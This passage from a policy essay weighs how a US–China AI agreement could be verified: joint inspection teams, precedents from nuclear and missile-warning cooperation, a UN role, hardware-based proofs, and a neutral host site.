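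Joint American–Chinese teams would be more useful for daily work such as keeping the register of chips and staffing an incident room. The most encouraging precedent is the agency that Brazil and Argentina set up in 1991 to check each other's nuclear material. Each country's inspectors visit the other's sites and report to a common secretariat. But the two countries had been improving relations for years before they created the agency.

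The United States and Russia have a mixed record of working together on missile warning. At the end of 1999, Russian officers sat beside Americans at an air base in Colorado to make sure that computer faults at the turn of the year didn't set off a false missile warning. It went well, and in June 2000 the two presidents agreed to open a permanent joint warning centre in Moscow. It never opened, partly because the governments couldn't agree on who would pay taxes and who would be liable for damage. A neutral host could have offered standard terms on both in a host agreement. Joint teams may therefore work better in a neutral building than in either capital.

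A UN body would have an advantage with the many countries that have no seat in an American–Chinese council. Stauffacher would have the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts, review the training threshold. The UN could also circulate warnings about AI incidents to every government, including those outside the agreement. The UN is a weaker choice for inspections in the United States, which voted against the panel's membership in February 2026 and opposes global governance of AI. China would find it easier to accept a UN role in public, though perhaps not UN inspectors in its own data centres.

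Technical proofs can replace some human inspectors. If hardware can show that a company used the code it declared, and a second check on the rival's own equipment gives the same answer, neither side has to trust a neutral inspector on that point. Proofs are also better than any human at checking millions of records without revealing them. But they cannot check a cluster that nobody has found. Scher and colleagues point out that remote checks on chips are still at an early stage and that a government could probably get around them if nobody knew where the chips were. Inspectors would first have to count and seal the hardware, which a neutral team could do as well as any other.

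Proofs would make a neutral host easier to accept because they would reduce the damage it could do. The parties would still need a physical site, and its location would matter most when relations were at their worst. If the United States and China expelled each other's diplomats, the inspectors in both capitals would go home too, and a joint office in Washington or Beijing would close. A joint office in Vienna or Geneva could stay open as long as both governments kept sending people to it.
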